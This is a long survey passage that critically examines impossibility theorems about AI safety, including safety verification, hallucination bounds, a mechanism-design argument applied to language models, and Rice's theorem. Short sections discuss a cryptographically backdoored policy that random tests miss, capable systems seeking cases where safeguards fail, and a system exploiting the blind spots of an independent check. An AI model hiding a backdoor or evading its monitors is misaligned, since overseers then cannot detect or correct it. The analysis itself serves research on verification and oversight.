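Yao (2025), in *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*, claims more broadly that any network complex enough to be useful is too complex to be safe. A universal approximator is a family of networks that can come as close as desired to any continuous function. Yao argues that typical functions are full of "catastrophes", and that a useful network must therefore contain them. But such a family can approximate harmless functions too, and a particular trained network doesn't necessarily have a dangerous policy just because its architecture could represent one.

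The paper's numbers depend on what counts as a catastrophe. For ReLU networks, Yao counts every boundary where a unit switches on or off. Yao calculates that in a network with 100 units and two inputs, about 43% of the input space is within 0.01 of a boundary or otherwise "catastrophically unstable". Crossing a boundary changes the slope of the output but doesn't make the output jump. For example, if the input to max(0, x) moves from −0.01 to 0.01, the output rises by 0.01.

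Yao calculates that the largest safe network has about 0.00003 parameters, so even a thermostat with one adjustable number would be too complex. The formula behind this figure also implies that the unstable share grows as the permitted distance from a boundary shrinks. This is impossible, because fewer points lie within 0.001 of a boundary than within 0.01.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes a definition closer to ordinary usage. Performance is harmful if it is worse than what would have happened with no AI agent. It is more catastrophic the closer it falls to the value of a world unrelated to human preferences, in which the benefits of past human activity are gone. A robot that knocks over a vase causes harm but not a catastrophe. Neither a change of slope nor a misranked pair of policies shows that a system is catastrophic in this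 sense.

Yao's best evidence is the empirical finding that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an input can make real networks fail badly. Yao concedes that random inputs rarely trigger such failures and that networks are useful in practice. The evidence therefore supports only a warning that a network that performs well on typical inputs may still fail on others.

### The cost of checking

*The Alignment Trap* also contains a valid hardness result. For any logical formula with m true-or-false variables, one can build a policy that acts safely on exactly those inputs that make the formula true. The policy is perfectly safe if and only if the formula is always true. Checking this is coNP-complete. A single counterexample shows that the policy is unsafe, but nobody knows an efficient general way to confirm that there are none.

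Yao extends the result to any tolerance below 2^(−m), the error rate of a policy that fails on a single m-bit input. For a tolerance of one in a billion, this covers inputs of up to 29 bits, and a computer could try all of the about 537 million inputs of that length. With longer inputs, a policy that fails on one input meets the tolerance, so this proof no longer applies. Yao still places such tolerances in the hard region for any sufficiently complex system, although the region shrinks as m grows.

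Random testing can separate clearly good policies from clearly bad ones, though deciding whether an error rate is just above or just below a threshold can still be hard. If a policy passes n independent tests, its error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that the error rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 tests, and showing that it is below one in a billion takes about three billion. The number of tests needed grows as the tolerated error rate shrinks, but it does not grow exponentially with the length of the input.

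Random tests don't protect against someone who chooses the inputs. Yao describes a policy with a cryptographic backdoor and argues that no efficient check can find it. About half of all inputs trigger the backdoor in Yao's construction, so ten random tests would miss it only about one time in a thousand. But they would almost certainly miss a backdoor triggered only by a single secret password.

### Failures that are catastrophic at any rate

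Yao's best reply is that even an error rate of one in a million is unacceptable if a single failure could be catastrophic. At one failure per billion decisions, a system that makes 1,000 decisions a second would fail about every 11.6 days. Yao adds that capable systems pursuing the wrong goals would seek out the rare cases where safeguards fail, and that nobody can learn from a failure that ends everything.

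The measure-zero argument still fails despite this reply, because one in a billion is still a tolerance, but the reply shows how strict a useful tolerance may have to be. At 1,000 decisions a second, three billion tests would take about 35 days, and developers would have to repeat them for each new version. The tests would also need to resemble real use, which is hardest to achieve for disasters that have never happened.

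An independent check can prevent some errors from becoming catastrophes. If it stops 999 of every 1,000 dangerous actions, the system can fail once in a million decisions and still meet the one-in-a-billion target. But the two failure rates can be multiplied this way only if the check is no more likely to fail when the system does. A system that looks for actions the check will miss breaks that assumption, and tests on random inputs may not reveal the problem.

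## Limits on truthful text generation

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. Several theorems are supposed to show that hallucination is inevitable, but they rule out different things. One concerns models that have to be right whatever the truth turns out to be. Another concerns models whose probabilities match their training data, and others concern producing every true statement without any false ones, or checking whether a model does so. (Karpowicz's theorem, which uses the economics of public goods, is different again.)

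### A truth that defeats every model

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) represents the truth as a function f that gives exactly one correct output for every input. It defines a model as hallucinating if, at every stage of training, the model's output differs from f's on some input. This is broader than the usual meaning, because "I don't know" counts as a hallucination unless f gives that answer.

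Their proof uses diagonalisation, a method from Georg Cantor's work on infinite sets that also underlies Rice's theorem about checking programs. List all the models, counting each stage of training as a separate model, and list all possible questions. Then choose a truth that differs from model 1's answer to question 1, from model 2's answer to question 2, and so on. With numerical answers, adding 1 along the diagonal is enough:

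| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **4** | 7 | 2 |
| Model 2 | 4 | **5** | 2 |
| Model 3 | 1 | 5 | **9** |
| Truth | 5 | 6 | 10 |

Every model now gets at least one question wrong. The same construction works for any infinite list of models that a program can generate. If the truth on question i instead differs from every answer given by the first i models, every model makes infinitely many errors. Since a single model is a list of one, every computable model gets at least one question wrong under some computable truth.

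The proof defines the truth using the models' answers. The right answer to question 1 is 5 only because model 1 answered 4. If the truth is computable and fixed in advance, the program that computes it is a model that is never wrong. The proof therefore depends on an unrestricted domain of possible truths, much as Arrow's proof depends on an unrestricted domain of rankings. Xu and colleagues argue that the result applies to real models because their formal world is part of the real one. That doesn't follow, because a model that would be wrong if the truth were different may still be right about the actual truth.

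Some of Xu and colleagues' examples avoid this objection because they concern tasks with a fixed answer. A model that runs in polynomial time can't list all 2ⁿ strings of n letters from a two-letter alphabet once n is large, and no algorithm can always decide whether one statement of first-order logic follows from another. A model will sometimes fail to answer such questions correctly, but it could decline to answer instead of giving a wrong answer. Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They also say that their main theorem doesn't apply to models that can consult outside sources of knowledge.

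### Infinitely many errors, rarely met

In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) strengthen the diagonal argument but dispute its importance. They prove that a single ground truth can make every computable model err on infinitely many inputs. But infinitely many errors can still be rare. Suppose users ask question i with probability 1/2ⁱ. A model that is wrong on every question after the twentieth makes infinitely many errors, but users encounter one only about once in a million questions.

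Suzuki and colleagues prove that, for any truth and any distribution of questions, enough correct training data can make the probability of error as small as desired. They escape impossibility by accepting a small error rate rather than by restricting the domain, which includes even truths that no program can compute.

Their proof uses a program that memorises every question and answer in its training data and returns a blank for anything else. If the training questions come from the same distribution as users' questions, enough data will cover almost everything users ask, but the amount needed can grow exponentially with the length of the questions. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 characters. A cleverer method would not help in the worst case. If there are at most half as many training examples as possible questions, every method errs at least half the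 time on average for some set of correct answers and some distribution of questions.

Real questions and answers have patterns, so Suzuki and colleagues don't regard these numbers as a forecast. Their theorem shows that infinitely many errors need not be a practical problem, but it doesn't show that a realistic amount of data makes errors rare.

If the program returns a blank, that counts as a hallucination unless a blank is an acceptable answer. If "I don't know" were always acceptable, the program could return that instead and never hallucinate, however little data it had.

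### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves a statistical minimum on the rate of hallucination for arbitrary facts that no rule predicts, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday. The theorem assumes ideal training data, with no false statements and at most one such fact per document.

They also assume that the model is calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, a language model is calibrated here if the statements it generates with a given probability have, on average, that same probability in the text it learned from. The argument has three steps:

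1. Take the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data and divide it by the number of documents, n. This share estimates the probability that the next document would contain a fact the model hasn't seen. The estimate comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good.
2. A calibrated model must give roughly this much probability to statements that are not in its training data.
3. The model can't tell which of these statements are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones. Nearly all of this probability therefore goes to false statements.

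With probability at least 99% over the training data,

hallucination rate ≥ share seen once − miscalibration − 300 · (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n.

The formula also requires all unseen statements to be equally likely to be true, though Kalai and Vempala prove weaker versions without this.

Suppose 200,000 of a million documents contain a fact that appears nowhere else, so the share is 20%. If there are a million possible falsehoods for every fact, the last two terms are 0.0003 and 0.007, and a perfectly calibrated model hallucinates in at least 19.3% of its outputs. With a miscalibration of 0.15, the minimum falls to 4.3%, and with a miscalibration of 0.2, the theorem gives no positive minimum. The bound can't be much higher in general, because Kalai and Vempala describe a nearly calibrated method whose hallucination rate never exceeds the share of facts seen once.

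The theorem doesn't cover facts that follow rules, such as arithmetic, and it gives a low minimum hallucination rate for facts that many documents repeat. References to published articles usually appear in many places, so the theorem doesn't explain why models invent them. Kalai and Vempala suggest other causes, such as the model's limited capacity.

Their framework also defines facts unusually. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the framework has no separate notion of truth, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even if the statement is true.

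### Declining to answer

Kalai and Vempala say that their result does not make hallucination inevitable, because developers can give up calibration. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, develop this point by adding prompts and the answer "I don't know". In their model, each question has one correct answer, chosen at random, and at least E wrong ones. With probability at least 99%,

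error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them whose question appears with an answer exactly once, and δ measures miscalibration.

A birthday question has 364 wrong answers. The earlier formula is useless here because its 300/364 term is 0.82, far more than a 20% share. The corresponding term in the new formula is only 2/364, or 0.005. With 100 million examples, s = 20% and δ = 0, the next term is 0.015, so the error rate is at least 18%. With one million examples, that term is 0.118 and the minimum is only 7.7%. The paper's introduction leaves out these terms and states that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, one should expect errors on at least 20%.

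δ is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the training text assign to the responses the model rates as fairly likely. It should be small after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. If the totals differ, scaling the model's probabilities for those responses up or down would improve its predictions, so good training removes most of the difference. Later stages train the model for other goals and can increase δ. For example, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

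A program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions they cover and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, so Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have only been pretrained. In the birthday case with 100 million examples, a model with no errors must have a calibration error δ of at least 0.18. This may not matter much, because calibration here means imitating text by people who usually knew the birthdays they wrote about, and the model doesn't know them.

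The main drawback of abstention is that some questions go unanswered. The model also has to distinguish its reliable answers from its guesses, or it will decline questions it could have answered correctly. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that a model's internal activations and its answers to follow-up questions help predict whether it is right.

### Why scoring rules reward guessing

Most tests of language models discourage abstention. Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. The first says "I don't know" to the remaining 40, while the second guesses and gets 4 right. A test that counts only correct answers gives the first model 60 points and the second 64, although the second also gave 36 false answers. Under this rule, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know", which always scores zero. Kalai and colleagues examined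 ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for admitting uncertainty.

They propose a penalty for wrong answers. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −k and "I don't know" scores 0, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of

p − k(1 − p).

This is positive when p is greater than k/(1 + k). For a penalty of 3, the threshold is 3/4. A model that is 80% sure has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 and should answer, while one that is 70% sure has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 and should decline. The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a 75% threshold, but that penalty sets the threshold at 67%. With a penalty of 3, the cautious model in the example still scores 60, but the guessing model scores 64 − 108 = −44.

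Kalai and colleagues want tests to state a confidence threshold in each question's instructions. At every threshold, the best strategy is then to answer if the probability of being right is above the stated level and otherwise decline. If the instructions don't mention the penalty, a model tuned to one penalty will do worse under another. They also argue that giving models a search engine doesn't solve the problem, because right-or-wrong marking still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

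### Validity and breadth

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, ask what a text generator can achieve without any assumptions about probabilities. An adversary chooses a set K of valid statements from a known, possibly infinite list of candidate sets. The adversary then reveals the members of K one at a time, in any order, eventually revealing every one. After each, the algorithm outputs a statement and gets no feedback on whether it is valid. The algorithm succeeds if, from some point on, all its outputs are members of K that the adversary hasn't yet revealed.

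Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had already studied the harder task of identifying K, and found that it is usually impossible. For example, suppose the statements are integers, and the candidates are all the evenly spaced sequences that extend forever, either upwards from some integer or in both directions. The adversary reveals 0, 1, 2 and so on. The algorithm must eventually guess "0 and up", since that may be the answer. The adversary then reveals −1 and continues upwards until the algorithm guesses "−1 and up", then reveals −2, and so on. K is then the set of all integers, and the algorithm has guessed wrongly infinitely many times.

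Generating new members of K is easy in this example. If the algorithm has seen 7 and 19, it can safely output 31, 43 and 55, because every candidate that contains 7 and 19 also contains those three numbers.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that an algorithm can succeed for every countable list of infinite candidate sets. At step t, it takes the first t candidates and discards any that don't contain all the examples so far. It calls a remaining candidate critical if every earlier remaining candidate contains it, so each critical candidate lies inside the critical ones before it. K eventually becomes critical and stays so, because some example eventually rules out each earlier candidate that doesn't contain all of K. From then on, the last critical candidate is K or a subset of K, so the algorithm can safely generate from it.

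So an algorithm can eventually stop hallucinating without identifying exactly what is true. But it never detects when it has stopped, and it may generate from smaller and smaller parts of K. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this narrowing to mode collapse, in which a generative model produces only a narrow range of outputs. They left open whether an algorithm could avoid this loss of breadth.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, showed that a large family of language models cannot avoid the trade-off between generating only valid strings and covering all of the target language K. For example, suppose a generator has seen 0, 1, 2 and so on. To cover K exactly, it must include −5 if K is all the integers and exclude it if K starts at 0, so covering K exactly is much like identifying it.

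Giving up breadth can make a chatbot less useful, even though nobody needs it to produce every true statement. People ask particular questions, and a true statement about something else is no more useful to them than "I don't know".

### Detecting hallucinations

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, study whether hallucinations can be detected automatically instead of prevented. Their detector sees the members of K one at a time and can check whether a chatbot would ever produce a given statement. It has to decide whether all the chatbot's possible outputs are in K, and its verdict must be correct from some point on. They prove that this is possible for exactly those lists of candidates from which an algorithm can identify K, so it is usually impossible.

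The adversary from the previous example can defeat any such detector. Suppose the chatbot can output every integer. While the examples are 0, 1, 2 and so on, the detector must eventually report hallucinations, because K may start at 0. The adversary then reveals −1 and continues upwards until the detector reports hallucinations again, and so on. In the end K is all the integers, so the chatbot never hallucinates, but the detector has raised infinitely many false alarms. (Karbasi and colleagues use a different illustration, the multiples of an unknown number. It doesn't work, because the greatest common divisor of the examples eventually reveals the number.)

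Detecting hallucinations becomes possible when the detector is given labelled errors. Suppose it eventually sees every possible statement, labelled true or false. It can check whether the chatbot would produce each false statement, and raise an alarm as soon as it finds one that the chatbot would. If the chatbot has any false outputs, the detector will eventually raise an alarm, and otherwise it never will. Karbasi and colleagues see this as support for training on human feedback, which tells a model which answers are bad. However, the theorem sets no limit on how many labels the detector needs.

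The impossibility result also concerns the extreme task of deciding whether a chatbot would ever say anything false. Checking one answer can be much easier. For example, a checker can compare a chatbot's summary with the original document. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why errors of this kind should be unavoidable.

### How often current models guess

None of these theorems predicts how often a particular chatbot will hallucinate. The research firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a test of factual knowledge in many fields, which *AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes. What it calls the hallucination rate is the share of questions a model guessed wrongly, out of all those it didn't answer correctly. In October and November 2026 the firm reported very different rates for leading models:

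| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI), maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic), maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google), high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 4% |

A limit that applied equally to all language models could not explain this range. How a developer trains a model to handle uncertainty probably matters a great deal.

The rate doesn't measure how often a model answers or how often it is right. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. In September 2026, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis listed was 1%, for a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B. The most accurate model at the time was Claude Fable 5.1, which answered 67% of the questions correctly.

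A model that guesses wrongly on a larger share of the questions it doesn't answer correctly can still give fewer false answers overall. Suppose one model answers 90% of questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 60% of the rest, while another answers 20% correctly and guesses wrongly on 10% of the rest. The first gives false answers to 6% of all questions and the second to 8%.

When the test came out in November 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 both answered 39% of questions correctly, but GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81% and Grok 4's was 64%. GPT-5 therefore gave false answers to about 49% of all questions, and Grok 4 to about 39%.

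Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score that adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and ignores refusals, on a scale from −100 to 100. GPT-5 scores about −10 and Grok 4 about 0. The best score in September 2026 was 44, for GPT-6 Astra. In October the firm removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so later results aren't directly comparable.

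The net score uses a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, so guessing raises the expected score whenever an answer is more than 50% likely to be right. A model could score 44 by answering 72% of questions correctly and 28% wrongly, or by answering 44% correctly and declining the rest. With a penalty of 3, a model that declined those questions would still score 44, but one that answered every question would score −12.

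## A public-goods theorem applied to hallucination

Arrow's theorem concerns groups that can only vote. Economists have also proved impossibility theorems about groups that can use money to keep people honest. In *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control*, Michał Karpowicz applies one of these theorems to a language model, treating its parts as bidders competing to shape each answer.

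### Paying people to be honest

Suppose Ann and Ben are deciding whether to build a wall between their gardens. It costs $100, which they would split equally. After paying their shares, Ann would be $40 better off and Ben would be $20 worse off, so the wall is worth building. But if they decide by adding up the gains and losses they report, Ben can block it by claiming he would lose $50.

Theodore Groves found a solution in 1973. If the wall goes ahead, each person receives the amount the other reports gaining, or pays the amount the other reports losing. Ben receives $40 and Ann pays $20. Each ends up $20 better off, which is the total gain, so each wants the decision that is best for the two together and has no reason to lie. The designer can also adjust each person's payment by any amount that depends only on the other person's report. Green and Laffont (1979), in *Coalition Incentive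 Compatibility*, write out these payments and cite their earlier theorem that only these payments both make honesty always the best policy and lead to the efficient decision.

These payments don't add up to zero, so somebody else would have to contribute $20 here. In a version by Edward Clarke, people pay only if their report changes the decision, so Ann pays $20 and Ben pays nothing. The pair can't keep that $20, because if it went to Ben, he would receive whatever loss he claimed, and he could claim $39 instead of $20.

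No other adjustment solves this. Suppose Ann might gain $40 or $10, and Ben might lose $20 or gain $10. Before any adjustments, the payments to the two of them add up to:

| | Ben loses $20 | Ben gains $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann gains $40 | $20 | $50 |
| Ann gains $10 | $0 (no wall) | $20 |

The adjustments would have to cancel all four totals. Each adjustment depends on only one person's report, so this is possible only if the two diagonals of the table have the same sum. They add up to $40 and $50, so no such adjustments exist.

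Groves payments are also vulnerable to collusion. If an outsider covers the shortfall and Ann and Ben each add $100 to their reports, each receives $100 more. Green and Laffont show that adjustments can't prevent this kind of group manipulation.

### Restricting what people may want

If the four cases in the table are the only possible ones, a different kind of payment works. When Ann reports a gain of $10 and Ben a loss of $20, the wall is not built and Ben pays Ann $15. In the other three cases, nobody pays. Ann could get the wall by claiming to gain $40, but she would give up $15 for something worth $10 to her. Ben could avoid paying by claiming to gain, but the wall would then be built and he would lose $20.

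This works only because there are gaps between the possible values. Suppose Ann's gain could be anything from $10 to $40. When Ben loses $20, the wall is worth building if she gains more than $20. She will report her gain honestly, whether it is just above or just below $20, only if she receives exactly $20 when there is no wall. By the same reasoning, Ben must pay exactly $10, so the budget no longer balances.

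Holmström (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, proved that Groves payments remain the only option whenever any allowed valuation can change smoothly into any other without leaving the domain. Every convex domain meets this condition, because any weighted average of two allowed valuations is also allowed. Economists often assume concave or quadratic valuations. Both assumptions give convex domains, so neither makes new payments possible.

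A restriction can still help by making the Groves payments themselves balance. Groves and Loeb (1975), in *Incentives and public inputs*, found such a case for three or more people. Person i values a quantity K of a public good at θᵢK − K²/2, where only that person knows θᵢ. With three people, the best quantity is the average of the three θs, and the total value is

(θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃)²/6.

Multiplying this out gives squares and products of two θs, but no term involving all three. The designer can therefore cancel each term by adjusting the payment of someone whose report doesn't affect that term. If the θs are 1, 2 and 3, for example, the first and third people can each pay 1/6 and the second can receive 1/3. With only two people, the product θ₁θ₂ depends on both reports, so the designer can't cancel it this way.

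Laffont and Maskin (1980), in *A Differential Approach to Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*, turned this into a general test. For smooth valuations, balance is possible exactly when differentiating the highest achievable total value once with respect to each person's θ gives zero. Few domains pass this test. Valuations of the form K − θᵢK² fail it for any number of people, and Laffont and Maskin conjecture that the quadratic case is the only non-trivial one that passes.

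### Honesty on average

Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet instead weakened the honesty requirement. Their payments make honesty the best strategy on average, given shared beliefs about what other people are likely to want.

Suppose Ann and Ben both think that the four cases are equally likely. Each now receives the other's *expected* gain, given their own report, and the other person pays it:

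| Report | Payment received |
|---|---|
| Ann gains $40 | −$5 |
| Ann gains $10 | $5 |
| Ben loses $20 | $20 |
| Ben gains $10 | $25 |

The budget always balances because Ann and Ben pay only each other. If the wall is worth $40 to Ann and she says so, she can expect $40 − $5 = $35 before she pays Ben. Claiming $10 would halve the chance of a wall and give her an expected $20 + $5 = $25.

Honesty is no longer best in every case, though. If Ann knew that Ben also wanted the wall, she could claim to gain only $10, still get the wall, and be $10 better off. People may also refuse to take part. If Ann gains $10 from the wall, she expects to pay Ben $22.50 and get only $10 in return. She would join only if she received a fixed fee of at least $12.50, but if Ben loses $20 from the wall, he would pay at most $10.

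### An auction inside a language model

Karpowicz's bidders are components of a language model, such as attention heads, which carry information from one word of a text to another. Each component has its own knowledge, stored in its weights, and bids by becoming active. A mechanism combines the bids into a response and charges each component a payment, which may be negative. A component's utility is the value it places on the response minus its payment. Karpowicz makes four demands:

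- *Truthfulness.* Each component does best by reporting its knowledge accurately, whatever the others report.
- *Conservation.* The payments add up to zero. Karpowicz interprets this as a rule against creating information from nothing.
- *Participation.* Every component with relevant knowledge has a utility of at least zero.
- *Optimality.* The response has the highest possible total value to the components, minus a "hallucination cost". This cost counts missing facts as well as false ones, so it is broader than the usual meaning of hallucination.

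An earlier version of the paper claimed that these demands conflict for any question that needs knowledge from several components. The 2026 version limits the claim to questions where that knowledge is contested, which in the simplest case means that all the components share some relevant fact.

Suppose two attention heads both encode an important warning about a drug. An answer with the warning is worth 1, whether one head reveals it or both do. The diagonal test from the table adds the value when both reveal it to the value when neither does, giving 1 + 0, and compares that with the sum for the two cases where only one does, 1 + 1. These sums differ, so the payments can't balance. If each head encodes a different fact worth 1, the sums are equal (2 + 0 and 1 + 1), and balance is possible. With three heads, shared facts prevent balance only if all three heads share one, for the same reason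 that only a term involving all three θs would have prevented balance for Groves and Loeb.

The proof does not use the participation demand. It assumes, following Holmström, that components' valuations can vary smoothly, and it requires honesty to be best whatever the other components do. Karpowicz accepts that requiring honesty to be best only on average would restore balance. That standard seems more natural for a neural network, because training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss over many examples.

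Another way to escape the impossibility result is to give one component no influence on the answer. Similarly, Ann and Ben could hand the leftover $20 to a neighbour who has no say about the wall.

The definition of the best response matters even more. Karpowicz notes that if "best" meant only the lowest hallucination cost, the mechanism would choose the same response whatever the components reported. They would have no reason to lie, and payments of zero would meet all four demands. Under his main way of valuing responses, the conflict also disappears if the model can produce a single response that contains the whole relevant truth. For a question such as "What is the capital of Australia?", one word is enough. The theorem therefore depends on components placing their own values on responses, and on no available response satisfying them all.

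### Averaging and adding forecasts

Karpowicz's other two theorems replace these payments with a fixed accounting rule. In the second theorem, each component gives a probability to every possible next word, and the model takes a weighted average of these forecasts. Each forecast has a log loss of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. The rule averages the components' log losses with the same weights, then subtracts the log loss of the averaged forecast.

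Suppose two equally weighted components gave that word probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. Their losses are 0.105 and 0.693, which average 0.399. The averaged forecast gives the word a probability of 0.7 and has a loss of 0.357. The account is therefore out of balance by the difference, about 0.043, which is called the Jensen gap.

For log loss, the gap is positive exactly when the components assign different probabilities to the word that came next. If they all assign it 0.7, the gap is zero, even if their probabilities for every other word differ.

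The gap measures how much better the averaged forecast did than its components did on average, which is an ordinary advantage of combining opinions. Karpowicz instead describes it as a sign of excess confidence. He also cites a result by Roopesh Ranjan and Tilmann Gneiting that averaging different well-calibrated forecasts produces an underconfident one.

The third theorem covers a simplified transformer that adds up its components' scores for each word and then converts the totals into probabilities. The theorem defines a gap as the sum of the components' full losses minus the loss of the combined forecast. This gap is positive whenever there are at least two components and two possible words, even if the components agree. Within this model, a designer therefore has no condition to remove that would avoid the result.

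Suppose two components each assign equal probability to the same two words. The combined forecast is also 50–50, so combining them has added no confidence. But the account counts 0.693 twice and subtracts it only once, leaving a gap of 0.693. Describing the two components as one removes the gap without changing the model's output.

Karpowicz gives the example of a tiny transformer that continues "The quick brown". It correctly favours "fox", with a probability of 31.6%. The gap for its four components is 5.563, of which only 0.295 comes from disagreement between them. The rest depends on how spread out the final forecast is and on the number of components. He acknowledges that the gap depends on how one divides the model, and that neither the accounting rule nor this exact division necessarily applies to real transformers.

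### Do components have interests?

Ann and Ben need payments because they want different things and can choose what to report. An attention head can't choose, because its weights and input determine what it does. Karpowicz himself describes the components as algorithms and says that the real players are the people who design and train the model.

Training adjusts all of a model's weights to reduce one overall loss, so its components are more like a team with a shared goal than neighbours with competing ones. Groves payments give people a shared goal by making each person's payoff equal to the group's total, and ordinary training does the same for the components without payments.

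This also makes it unclear what a language model would lose from an unbalanced budget. Ann and Ben lose $20 of real money. Karpowicz proposes that a model's payments could represent shares of a limited resource, such as attention. But each attention head has a fixed total to distribute, while Groves payments can be arbitrarily large, so the comparison also needs a way to convert between the two. The theorem would apply more literally if separate companies were paid to contribute to a shared answer, since they could have real reasons to misreport what they know.

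An unbalanced account does not imply a false statement either, since the transformer's account was unbalanced when it correctly favoured "fox". Conversely, suppose two components that the model averages both give "Sydney" a probability of 95% as the capital of Australia, and "Canberra" 5%. The second theorem's account then balances perfectly, but the model will usually give the wrong answer. Karpowicz agrees that none of his theorems shows any particular answer to be false. They therefore give no information about how often a model hallucinates, unlike the statistical bounds for calibrated models.

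### Certifying support instead of truth

Karpowicz hypothesises that keeping components' knowledge separate might help avoid the conflict, but this still needs testing. He also considers retrieving passages from trusted documents and showing them to the user word for word before the model summarises them. He argues that this moves the problem to the summary, which again combines forecasts, and that the user may not notice a subtle error in it.

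He doesn't recommend conservation as a safety rule either. He shows that a stricter form of conservation, where reasoning may add no relevant information at all, would rule out every useful step of reasoning. This follows almost directly from his definitions.

His main proposal is to check whether evidence supports an answer. An operator chooses a set of documents and the reasoning steps that the model may use. An answer is supported if every claim in it can be derived from the question and the documents using those steps. An answer can still include new claims if they can be derived this way.

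The check doesn't require knowing the truth. Karpowicz proves that a computer can carry it out if the answer contains finitely many claims and an algorithm can decide whether each one follows. The second condition allows reasoning that applies simple rules to a finite list of facts, but rules out full first-order logic. The proof also assumes that the checker knows which claims an answer makes, which can be hard to establish for ordinary prose.

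Because the check tests whether the documents support an answer, it can reject true answers and accept false ones. If the documents cover only Australia's population and largest cities, the check would reject the true answer "Canberra" as unsupported. If a document states that water boils at 100°C at every altitude, the check would accept that figure for the summit of Everest, where the true value is about 70°C. An operator can add documents so that the check rejects fewer true answers, but each addition may also lead it to accept more false ones.

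## Deciding whether a system is aligned

A program that compares an answer with a set of documents checks one answer at a time. A developer might prefer a program that analyzes an AI system's code before release and determines whether the system will ever misbehave. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, shows that no such program can be correct for every possible system.

### Rice's theorem

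The theorem builds on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a program will stop on a given input or run forever. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this correctly in every case. If one could, we could write a program that takes any program's code, uses the algorithm to predict whether that program stops when given its own code, and then does the opposite. Given its own code, our program would stop exactly when the algorithm predicted it wouldn't.

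Now suppose a checker could decide whether any program ever deletes a user's files. To find out whether program A stops on input i, we write a new program T with two steps:

1. Run A on i in a simulation, where A can't touch any real files.
2. If A stops, delete the user's files.

T deletes the files exactly if A stops. The checker's verdict on T would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such checker exists.

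The same argument works for any property that depends only on what programs do and that some programs have and others lack. If a program that runs forever and does nothing has the property, we pick a program B that lacks it; otherwise, we pick a B that has it. We then let T behave like B once A has stopped. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself, such as having fewer than a thousand lines, which are easy to check.

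*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; journal version 2021) uses this argument to conclude that no program can reliably decide whether a superintelligent machine will harm people.

Rice's theorem concerns checkers that can take any program as input, always reach a verdict and are never wrong. Programmers already use checkers that don't meet all three conditions. The type checkers in many programming languages approve only programs that they can show to be free of certain errors, and reject the rest, including some that would have run correctly. A checker that rejected everything would also never approve a bad program, so a checker's usefulness depends on how many good programs it approves.

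### Systems that always stop

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) restricts the domain instead. It assumes that developers have a judge, a function that takes an input and an output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. It proposes that developers build systems only from verified parts, combine them only in ways that preserve the verified property, and guarantee that every system stops.

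Preserving the property when components are combined is the hard part. One component might read medical records and another might post text on a public website. Each may be harmless alone, but together they can publish a patient's records. A proof about each component is therefore not enough without one about how they interact.

Guaranteeing that a system stops is easier. An ordinary neural network always stops because it performs a fixed number of operations, such as additions and multiplications. If its input is L bits long, a computer could in principle run it on all 2^L inputs and apply the judge to each output. Alignment with the judge is therefore decidable, though checking every input is rarely practical. Melo and colleagues give 2^80 as an example of a tractable limit, but 80 bits hold only ten characters of ordinary text, and a million computers that each checked a billion cases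 a second would need about 38 years to check that many.

Melo and colleagues also suggest that guaranteed stopping makes other properties decidable, which is true only if the inputs or the running time are limited. Consider a program that takes a number n, runs program A for n steps, and misbehaves if A has finished by then. It stops on every input, but it misbehaves on some input exactly when A eventually stops, so no checker can correctly decide whether every program of this kind misbehaves. A fixed limit on the total number of steps makes checking possible, because a program that stops within a million steps can read at most a million symbols of its input, so there are only finitely many cases to check.

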